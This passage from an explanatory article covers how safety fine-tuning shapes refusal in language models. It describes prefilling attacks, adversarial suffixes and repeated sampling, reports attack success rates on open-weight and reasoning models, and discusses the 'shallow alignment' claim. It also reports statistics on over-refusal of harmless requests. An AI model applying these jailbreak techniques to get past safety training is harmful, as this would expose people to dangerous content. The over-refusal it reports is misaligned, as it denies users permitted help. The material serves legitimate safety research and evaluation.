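# How safety fine-tuning shapes a language model's response to affirmative prefixes and adversarial suffixes

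## How chat models are trained to refuse, and how refusal is measured

Chat models are language models trained to answer messages as an assistant. Part of that training, called safety fine-tuning or safety alignment, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into a house. Many models that refuse a plain request will answer it if their reply already begins with agreement, such as "Sure, here is" (an affirmative prefix). A request can have a similar effect if it ends with an adversarial suffix, which is a string found by automated search. Both effects give evidence about what safety fine-tuning changes in a model.

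### Tokens and the probability of a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next one. Software then picks a token, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the likeliest (greedy decoding), appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each prediction depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor per token, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

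$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reply, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the reply tokens before it.

A reply can be very unlikely as a whole even when every token after the first is likely. In an invented example where each word is one token, a model responding to a harmful request gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, "cannot" 0.8 after "I", and "help" 0.5 after "I cannot". The opening "I cannot help" then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The same model gives "Sure" 0.01 as the first token, "here" 0.9 after "Sure", and "is" 0.95 after "Sure here", so "Sure here is" has probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.00855. This opening is unlikely almost entirely because "Sure" is an unlikely first token. Once "Sure" is in place, the other two words follow with probability 0.855.

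Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert describes a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy.

### The chat template

Developers turn text continuation into conversation with a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens around each message. In a common format, the user's turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user", the message, and a closing marker. The input then ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model generates text until it produces the closing marker. A system message with the developer's standing instructions may come before the user's turn. The markers differ between model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists separate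 sets for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and notes that Gemma's template has no system role.

Template tokens are the fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply, and the ones that announce the assistant's turn are called the assistant header. The template tokens are the last ones the network processes before the reply begins, which is why *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) concentrates its analysis on them. The network processes the template, the request and the reply as one sequence. Only convention reserves the space after the header for the model, so anyone who controls the raw input can write the start of the reply, which is called prefilling.

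### What the training methods reward

Developers usually teach refusal with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and a method based on preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example requests with the replies it should give, and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution with its current weights $\theta$. Developers commonly leave the request's own tokens out of the sum. To teach refusal they mix harmful requests, each paired with a written refusal, into ordinary training data. It takes few of them: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. What SFT rewards is imitation, one token at a time. A demonstration that begins "I cannot help" raises the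 probability of "cannot" after "I" and of "help" after "I cannot". It adds no term to the loss for what should follow "Sure, here is".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole replies. In the usual pipeline, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise, developers sample two replies to each prompt from the SFT model and ask people which is better. They then train a reward model $r$, typically a language model altered to output a single number, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

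$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Reinforcement learning next adjusts the chat model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes drift away from a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the people comparing replies prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when it is harmless, the reward model learns to score replies accordingly. This training scores replies the chat model has generated itself and discourages bad ones, whereas plain SFT only provides examples to copy.

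Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It works with the ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much likelier a reply has become than it was under the reference model. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

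Let $y_w$ be a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, and updates are larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO therefore rewards a margin relative to the reference model, and the preferred reply need not become likely in absolute terms.

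Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with SFT, with SFT on written-out safety reasoning, and with a preference method called ORPO. They found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the network computes refusal.

### Comparing two models token by token

The penalty in the RLHF objective is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and researchers use the same quantity to measure what training has changed. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary, it is the average, weighted by $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between them. Applied to an aligned model and its base model at position $t$ of a reply, it becomes the per-token KL divergence:

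$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Both models receive the same request and the same earlier reply tokens, so $D_t$ measures only how far their next-token predictions differ at that point. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

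Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the aligned model gives "I" probability 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.34. If the aligned model gives 0.5 and 0.5 at a later position and the base model gives 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence there is about 0.005. Swapping the two models in the first case gives 1.91, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The result also depends on which reply fills the earlier positions, so a curve of $D_t$ measured along harmful answers can look quite different from one measured along refusals.

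### Inside a transformer layer

Chat models are nearly all transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each token position carries a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Leaving out some details, Arditi and colleagues write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

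Attention moves information between positions. At position $i$, it takes as input the residual stream at that position and earlier ones only. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream without overwriting it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score for each vocabulary entry, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

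The network computes the first token of the reply from the residual stream at the last template token, so information about the request can affect the first token only if attention has carried it to that position. For later tokens, attention can also draw on the reply so far. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can separate one layer's contribution from the rest, or remove a component of the stream and observe whether the model still refuses.

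### Testing for refusal

A test of refusal needs a set of harmful requests and a judge, which is a procedure that labels the replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 categories of harmful use. JailbreakBench has 100 requests.

The simplest judge is phrase matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether a reply without those words is harmful, or even coherent. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported a second score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful content. Qi and colleagues instead used GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to judge the replies.

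Phrase matching has become a less reliable way to measure refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts through six commercial models and compared matching on opening phrases with the agreed verdict of two model judges. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Opus 5, matching gave a lower rate than the judges, 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because that model phrases its refusals conversationally. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also found phrase matching less reliable for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Model judges have weaknesses too, mostly in deciding what counts as harmful.

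The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which the judge rates the model's output harmful under an attack. Qi and colleagues call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate, and an attack success rate means little without that baseline. The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts each request gets. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, count a request as a success if any of up to 115 attempts produces a reply that two judges both rate as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. They give their no-attack baseline 115 attempts as well. If a model produced such a reply on 2% of attempts, independently each time, its rate would be about 90% under that rule and 2% with one attempt per request, so rates from studies with different rules are not comparable.

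A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these tests, so researchers pair them with a test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are benign, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). In a typical XSTest prompt, the user asks how to kill a Python process, and Llama 2 declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". The over-refusal rate is the share of these harmless prompts that the model refuses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones. One cause of over-refusal is that harmful requests in the training data share vocabulary with harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) points to words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are routine in database work.

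Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.3% of toxic ones. The corresponding rates were 0.8% and 0.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 40.7% and 11.7% for Airavata-7B, which did badly on both. Because the audit compares different models, it doesn't show whether making a particular model refuse more would make it less helpful, which is the trade-off a developer faces.

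Over-refusal has also become harder to detect with older tests. In Jordan's August 2026 data, the six models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15% to 45% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer and more adversarial set.

### Filters around the model

In a commercial service, a refusal can come from a classifier rather than the chat model. The provider can run one classifier on the request before the model answers and another on the output before the user receives it. Jordan separated these layers and found that the input classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts sent to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 790, so the classifier accounted for about half of the apparent refusals. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, had no input blocks on the same prompts.

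Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot depend on such filters. Struppek and colleagues point out that a user who runs the model locally can switch the filters off, leaving only the behaviour trained into the weights. That user also controls the template, the sampling settings and the opening tokens of the reply.

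## What models do after an affirmative opening

Prefilling means fixing the first $k$ tokens of a chat model's reply from outside and letting the model sample the rest. As Struppek and colleagues define it, the first token that the model picks for itself is

$$y_{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

where $x$ is the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is the fixed opening. Sampling then continues as usual.

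Prefilling supplies the opening so that the model doesn't have to produce it, while leaving the weights and the request unchanged. In the invented example above, "Sure here is" had a probability of 0.00855 as the start of a reply to a harmful request. Suppose the model goes on to give harmful instructions 60% of the time after those words. A harmful reply with that opening would then appear in about 0.5% of samples without prefilling (0.00855 × 0.6) and 60% with it. A test that only sends requests would almost never elicit such a reply, because the model so rarely produces the full opening on its own.

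When the opening words of its reply are fixed, the model continues as if it had written them. In a harmless example from *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide by the French AI company Mistral, the user writes "Hi there!" and the developer fixes "I'm kind" as the opening. The model completes the sentence with "and new here" and asks for patience with its mistakes.

### What prefilling is not

A user can ask the model in a message to begin its reply with "Sure". This changes the prompt $x$, but the model still picks every token of the reply, so it can refuse from the first token. Models can fail to follow even harmless instructions about how to reply. Mistral describes models that drift out of French although the system message tells them to answer only in French. Its remedy is to supply a French sentence as the start of the reply.

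Software can also break a prefill, which works only if the chat template leaves the last message open. In *Partial Mode Support*, the Hugging Face user bibibi12345 reported that the formatting code released with the open-weight model Kimi K3 treats a final assistant message as finished and starts a new, empty one. The model would then receive "Sure, here is" as an earlier message and start its reply from scratch. An experiment using such code would measure how the model responds to a strange conversation history, and could make the model look more robust to prefilling than it is.

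A model can also reach a non-refusal opening by chance. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.01 as the first token, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent samples will start with it. From that token on, the model samples from the same distribution as it would after a prefilled "Sure". Qi and colleagues obtained harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on 54.9% of their test requests just by sampling under varied settings.

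An adversarial suffix makes an affirmative opening likely, but the model still generates every token of the reply. Attackers usually search for a suffix that raises the probability of a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Qi and colleagues call this a surrogate objective, since the attacker wants the harmful answer but optimises only its first words. The suffix stays in the input for the whole reply, so it can also influence later tokens directly. The opening may therefore be only part of the reason a suffix succeeds, whereas prefilling isolates the opening's effect.

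### Base models given the opening of a refusal

Prefilling can push a model toward refusal as well as compliance, and an early experiment used it to make models without safety training look safe. In 2024, Qi and colleagues started each reply from the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with a short refusal phrase that the aligned versions use. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

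Without a fixed opening, the Llama base model gave harmful output on 68.6% of requests and the Gemma base model on 85.4%. Adding a fixed opening lowered the rates to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The aligned models' rates were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma without a fixed opening.

The wording of the prefix mattered. The Llama base model still gave harmful responses to 14.4% of requests after "I apologize", but to only 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". A plausible reason is that an answer can still follow an apology alone, while "but I cannot" nearly rules one out. Qi and colleagues attribute the overall effect to pretraining, in which a base model learns that a sentence that starts by declining to do something rarely goes on to do it.

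The judge in this experiment assessed only whether the output was harmful. A base model that apologised and then wandered off the subject would have counted as safe, so the low rates aren't evidence that base models write good refusals. They still imply that a developer could get most of the way to a low harmfulness rate by changing only how replies begin. Qi and colleagues measured per-token KL divergence to investigate whether safety fine-tuning does little more than that in practice.

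### Aligned models given the opening of a harmful answer

For the opposite test, Qi and colleagues generated a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. They then fixed the first $k$ tokens of each answer as the start of the aligned model's reply and let the model continue. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate, averaged over three runs, rose with $k$ as follows.

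| Fixed tokens | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% |
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the increase comes from the first five tokens, or a few words. The next 35 tokens add about 15 percentage points, and the increase from 20 to 40 tokens is smaller than the variation between runs. The openings came from real harmful answers, so a longer opening also gave the model more of the answer's content. The table therefore combines the effect of agreeing with the effect of having started to explain.

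With 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the judge still rated 43% of outputs as not harmful, so even this early chat model could sometimes stop or change course. Later studies, mostly of methods meant to strengthen that ability, prefill openings of up to hundreds of tokens.

These results come from one small model from 2023. They established the effect and gave later work a baseline, but they are a poor guide to how current models behave.

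### Open-weight models in 2026

The broadest recent measurement is the February 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 and 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests that are hard to interpret as innocent, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This removes one common source of disagreement between judges, which is whether a borderline request deserved a refusal.

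Two models judged each reply. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored how much the reply would help someone carry out the harmful purpose, on a scale from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard gave a yes-or-no verdict. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard answered "yes". Neither judge received the prefilled opening, so harmful wording there could not raise the score by itself.

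The 115 attempts per request came from 23 kinds of opening in five versions each. The study's broader success rate counts a request as a success if any attempt works. A narrower rate uses only the kind of opening that did best against each model, and requires at least one of that kind's five versions to work. Picking the best kind after seeing the results slightly inflates the attack's success rate. The researchers gave the baseline the same advantage by splitting its 115 unprefilled replies into 23 groups of five and reporting the best group.

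The narrower rate was already high for most of the large recent models, at 74% for GLM-4.7 and above 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. With all 115 attempts, the rate came close to 100% for nearly every model. The exception among the large recent models was the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%.

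How much of this is due to prefilling depends on the model. Without a fixed opening, DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) produced a harmful reply to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts. Most of the Llama models, the Qwen3 base models and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also had high baselines. For these models, prefilling mainly made already weak refusals fail more reliably. Kimi-K2-Thinking is clearer evidence of prefilling's effect, because it was among the models that refused most consistently at baseline and still exceeded 90% with a single kind of opening.

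The high totals come from trying many different openings, not from simple agreement. A generic affirmative sentence that didn't mention the request was among the least effective openings in the study. Its success rate averaged 19.6% across six recent models, while the three most effective kinds of opening averaged 67% to 74%. The popular view that any model will continue once it has said "Sure" is therefore out of date for these systems.

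Struppek and colleagues compared model sizes within five families and found similar attack success rates from the smallest to the largest. In one family, the Thinking models of the Qwen3-2507 release, the larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that architecture may play a part, since these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. However, the comparison uses the broader rate, which is close to 100% for most models and so leaves little room for a difference to appear. Larger models could still be modestly safer against an attacker with only a few attempts.

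The researchers acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so the results may not apply to highly technical questions. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct, although the researchers expect that most were, because the same models are accurate on ordinary questions. A manual check found a few misjudged replies in each direction. Newer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, came out too late to be included.

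### Reasoning models

An attacker can write the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought or the start of its final answer. In their main test, Struppek and colleagues wrote the start of the chain of thought. When the attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 or the reasoning models in the Qwen3 family, nearly all the harmful content was usually in the chain of thought, and the final answer was often a refusal.

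These models still refused after a harmful opening, but only once they had written harmful text in the chain of thought. The study counts such replies as successful attacks because that text was typically well organised and detailed. That is clearly right when a person runs the model locally and can read the whole output. On a service that hides the chain of thought, the user would see only the refusal.

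GPT-OSS behaved differently when the researchers fixed the start of its chain of thought. The larger of the two models produced harmful content for only 25% of requests, even with all 115 attempts. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers fixed the start of the final answer instead, with no reasoning before it, the rate was at least 99% for both sizes. The earlier figure of over 90% for GPT-OSS also comes from that condition.

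Both conditions use the same weights, so a difference in training can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that much of GPT-OSS's resistance depends on the model reasoning about the request before it answers. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning, because the position of the opening also changed. Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, is normally 96.2%, but fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all kinds of opening. This loss of capability gives limited protection, because many harmful requests require facts more than long reasoning.

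Qwen3-Next provides a looser comparison, because its Thinking and Instruct versions are separately trained models. The best general-purpose opening succeeded on about 32% of requests to the Thinking version, compared with more than 90% for the Instruct version. Openings written specifically for the Thinking version raised the success rate to 54.8%, and a further change to the attack raised it to 83.8%. An opening written specifically for GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the model's MATH-500 score by less than 5 points.

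Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of these models whose weights other developers had edited to remove refusal. With no prefilling and five attempts per request, the edited Qwen3-Next Thinking model gave successful harmful replies to 78.2% of requests, so a model that no longer refuses can evidently still fail to satisfy the judges on more than a fifth of them. The original model reached 75% across all 115 general-purpose openings, which is close enough to 78.2% to suggest that it resisted less than it seems to have, although the different numbers of attempts make the comparison rough. There is better evidence that the original model resists any single opening.

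### Ordinary uses and providers' rules

Developers mostly use prefilling for harmless purposes, most commonly to control the format. Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode* describes how to start the response with an opening curly bracket so that the model writes structured data (JSON) without an introductory sentence that a program would have to strip out. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes the same technique for program code, combined with an instruction to stop generating when the code block ends.

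Prefilling also lets a model continue existing text. In one example of Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*, the model completes a function from its first lines. In another, it resumes a story that was cut off when the reply reached its length limit. Prefilling also helps with role-play, since a reply that begins with a character's name tends to stay in character. Mistral says a short opening can replace a long system message to save tokens, but it recommends using both because an opening alone can lead to unpredictable answers.

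Mistral also presents prefilling as a safeguard. In an example from its guide, a user persuades a model to ignore a system message about respectful behaviour. The developer then starts the reply with a promise to answer with care and respect, which Mistral says makes the safeguard much harder to break. This applies the method of the refusal-opening experiment in a product, though Mistral gives no success rates. Mistral also notes that the same principle can make a model answer where it would normally refuse.

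As of early December 2026, several providers still allow prefilling through their APIs. Mistral offers it as a standard option and guarantees that the reply begins with exactly the given string. Moonshot AI supports it on Kimi K3. Alibaba Cloud supports it on many Qwen models, but not in thinking mode, where they write a chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek's feature, still in beta, is more permissive. Its *Chat Completions API* reference lists a field for fixing the start of the chain of thought as well as the start of the answer.

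Anthropic, by contrast, has dropped prefilling from its newer models. In 2024, Qi and colleagues had pointed to its prefilling interface as something an attacker could exploit. As late as November 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefilling to developers for controlling format, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent, though not with extended thinking, its chain-of-thought mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models, along with Claude Mythos Preview, now reject any request that ends with a partly written assistant message. Developers can still include assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

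Customers can no longer fix the opening of a reply, a technique called prefilling, on Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that these models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and does not give safety as the reason. For fixed formats, it recommends structured outputs, which constrain the reply to a given schema. For an interrupted reply, it advises quoting the last part in a new user message and asking the model to continue. The guide also lists steering around unnecessary refusals as a past use of prefilling, and says newer models need only a clear prompt for this.

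Earlier Claude models still accept prefilling, but their number is shrinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 remains on Anthropic's list of current models, but Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In the same notes, Anthropic warns developers moving from Haiku 4.5 to its October 2026 successor, Haiku 5.5, that prefilled requests can fail on the new model.

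A provider's rule does not apply to copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves. Such a model can refuse a prefilled request only if its training makes refusal likely after the affirmative opening as well as at the first token.

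## The claim that safety alignment is shallow

In 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind argued that prefilling, adversarial suffixes and repeated sampling work largely because of the same weakness, which they named shallow safety alignment. A model has it if safety training changed the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. The group presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and many later papers build on it.

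The argument runs as follows:

1. A refusal opening is enough to make even a base model appear safe.
2. Training gives a model almost no reward for being safe deeper in a reply.
3. Aligned and base models therefore differ mostly at the first few tokens.
4. Anything that changes the opening exposes behaviour that safety training left nearly unchanged.

Qi and colleagues do not claim that this explains every vulnerability. They also give no number for "few". Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a formal version. Alignment is shallow if, for any tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

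$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}\big) < \varepsilon_1 \ \text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \big\|\pi_{\text{aligned}} - \pi_{\text{base}}\big\| < \varepsilon_2 \ \text{ for } t > t_2$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of replies in the safety training data, and each term compares next-token distributions at position $t$. Before $t_1$ the aligned model matches the replies it trained on, and after $t_2$ it is almost the base model again. The definition puts no ceiling on $t_2$, so a model whose training changed the first 500 tokens could also satisfy it. Whether "a few tokens" is right has to come from measurement.

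### What a low probability can hide

The simplest illustration is a limiting case from Qi and colleagues. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Suppose safety training lowers the probability of $h_1$ to 0 but leaves the rest certain to follow once $h_1$ is there:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

A user who only sends requests will never see this answer. But the network computes a next-token distribution for any input, and if the input already contains $h_1$, the network always completes the answer from there.

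Real models never give a token a probability of exactly 0, so a more realistic case has small numbers in place of the zero. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with something other than a refusal 0.1% of the time, and that such an opening leads to harm 42% of the time. The 0.1% is invented. The 42% is about what Llama-2-7B-Chat did after five tokens of a harmful answer. One draw is then harmful with probability 0.001 × 0.42 = 0.00042, or about 0.04%. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 independent draws is

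$$1 - (1 - 0.00042)^{1000} \approx 0.34$$

A developer could improve this model by making non-refusal openings one-tenth as common, or by making harmful output less likely after such an opening. For the second change, the table uses a harm rate of 2.8%, which Qi and colleagues measured after five prefilled tokens in a model they had trained to recover from harmful openings.

| Model | Non-refusal opening | Harm after that opening | Harm in one draw | Harm in at least one of 1,000 draws | Harm when the opening is prefilled |
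|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 42% | 0.042% | 34% | 42% |
| Rarer opening | 0.01% | 42% | 0.0042% | 4.1% | 42% |
| Safer continuation | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.0028% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The two changes protect about equally well against repeated sampling, but making the opening rarer does not protect against prefilling. The calculation treats all requests alike. In practice, a model refuses some requests much more reliably than others, so harmful samples would be concentrated among the requests it refuses least reliably.

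### Is a refusal opening enough?

In the experiment that supports this premise, a prefilled refusal cut the Llama-2 base model's harmfulness rate from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. For training to exploit this effect easily, refusals should also begin alike, so that the model can learn one opening for nearly every harmful request. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. All of its refusals began with "I", followed by "cannot fulfill" in 96% of them and "apologize" in the other 4%. That is one model from 2023, and refusals in newer models are probably less uniform, since Jordan found that Opus 5 phrases its refusals conversationally.

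For shallow alignment to work, a base model must also be able to continue a refusal once it has started. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each token of the refusals and answers. For both, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. So pretraining already equips a model to continue either kind of response, and safety training could in principle work just by changing which kind the model starts.

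The same prefilling experiment contains some evidence against the strong reading. When Qi and colleagues started both versions of Llama-2 with "I apologize", the base model still gave harmful output on 14.4% of requests, and the aligned model on none. Since the openings were identical, the aligned model must have behaved differently after them. A refusal opening brings a base model's score most of the way to the aligned model's, but safety training evidently did something more. The experiment also can show only that a shortcut exists, not whether training takes it.

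### Does training reward safety at greater depth?

Qi and colleagues infer from how the training methods work that safety training rarely includes a harmful opening followed by a refusal. People who write example refusals do not begin them with harmful text, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which rarely begin harmfully once the model has learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues had no access to Llama 2's data or training pipeline, so they could not check how often such examples appeared. The inference is also weaker for early reinforcement learning, when a model that does not yet refuse reliably would produce some harmful replies and receive low scores for them.

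### Where do the two models differ?

The direct evidence comes from comparing the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Qi and colleagues gave both versions the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers, and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at each position in the answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They describe this as safety training having used most of its KL "budget" on those first tokens.

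Two 7-billion-parameter models are a narrow basis for a claim about alignment in general, but there were good reasons for choosing Llama and Gemma. Both had gone through more rigorous safety training than most open models, and the researchers judged them the closest available match to the leading proprietary models of the time. The measurement also requires the base model's weights, which companies do not release for proprietary chat models.

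The harmful answers were the GPT-3.5-Turbo ones from the prefilling test. An outside source was necessary because an aligned model seldom writes such answers itself, and fixed text gave both models exactly the same words. However, a fluent answer becomes easier to predict as it goes on. Two competent models may make similar predictions for the fortieth token because the previous 39 largely determine it, whatever the models' safety training. A falling curve would then partly reflect the predictability of the text.

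*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counted the vocabulary entries that a base model rated as more likely than an aligned model did. In harmful contexts, the count fell from 45 over the first three positions to 35 from about the fifteenth position on. In harmless contexts, it fell from 30 to 25. The gap between the models therefore narrows with depth on harmless text too, so a decline alone does not indicate safety training. The comparison pairs the Llama-3.1-8B base model with the chat model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with alignment.

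Part of the early divergence probably comes from conversational style. Qi and colleagues observed that alignment also makes Llama-2-7B-Chat assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" on ordinary requests. A base model lacks this tendency, so the two would differ at the first token even if the chat model had never been trained to refuse.

The late part of the curve matters just as much to the argument, and it does not go to zero. Bach and colleagues measured the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI and found about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The difference per token is largest at the opening, but most of the total difference can still come later. For example, if five tokens had a divergence of 1.8 and the next 95 had 0.5, the opening would contribute 9 and the remainder 47.5.

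KL divergence also has no direction. Qi and colleagues added this caveat in the conference version of their paper: a large divergence late in a reply could mean that the aligned model is safer there or that it is less safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training models in stages, avoids the problem with a signed measure. For each token of an unsafe answer, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) computes

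$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{u_t}{a_t}$$

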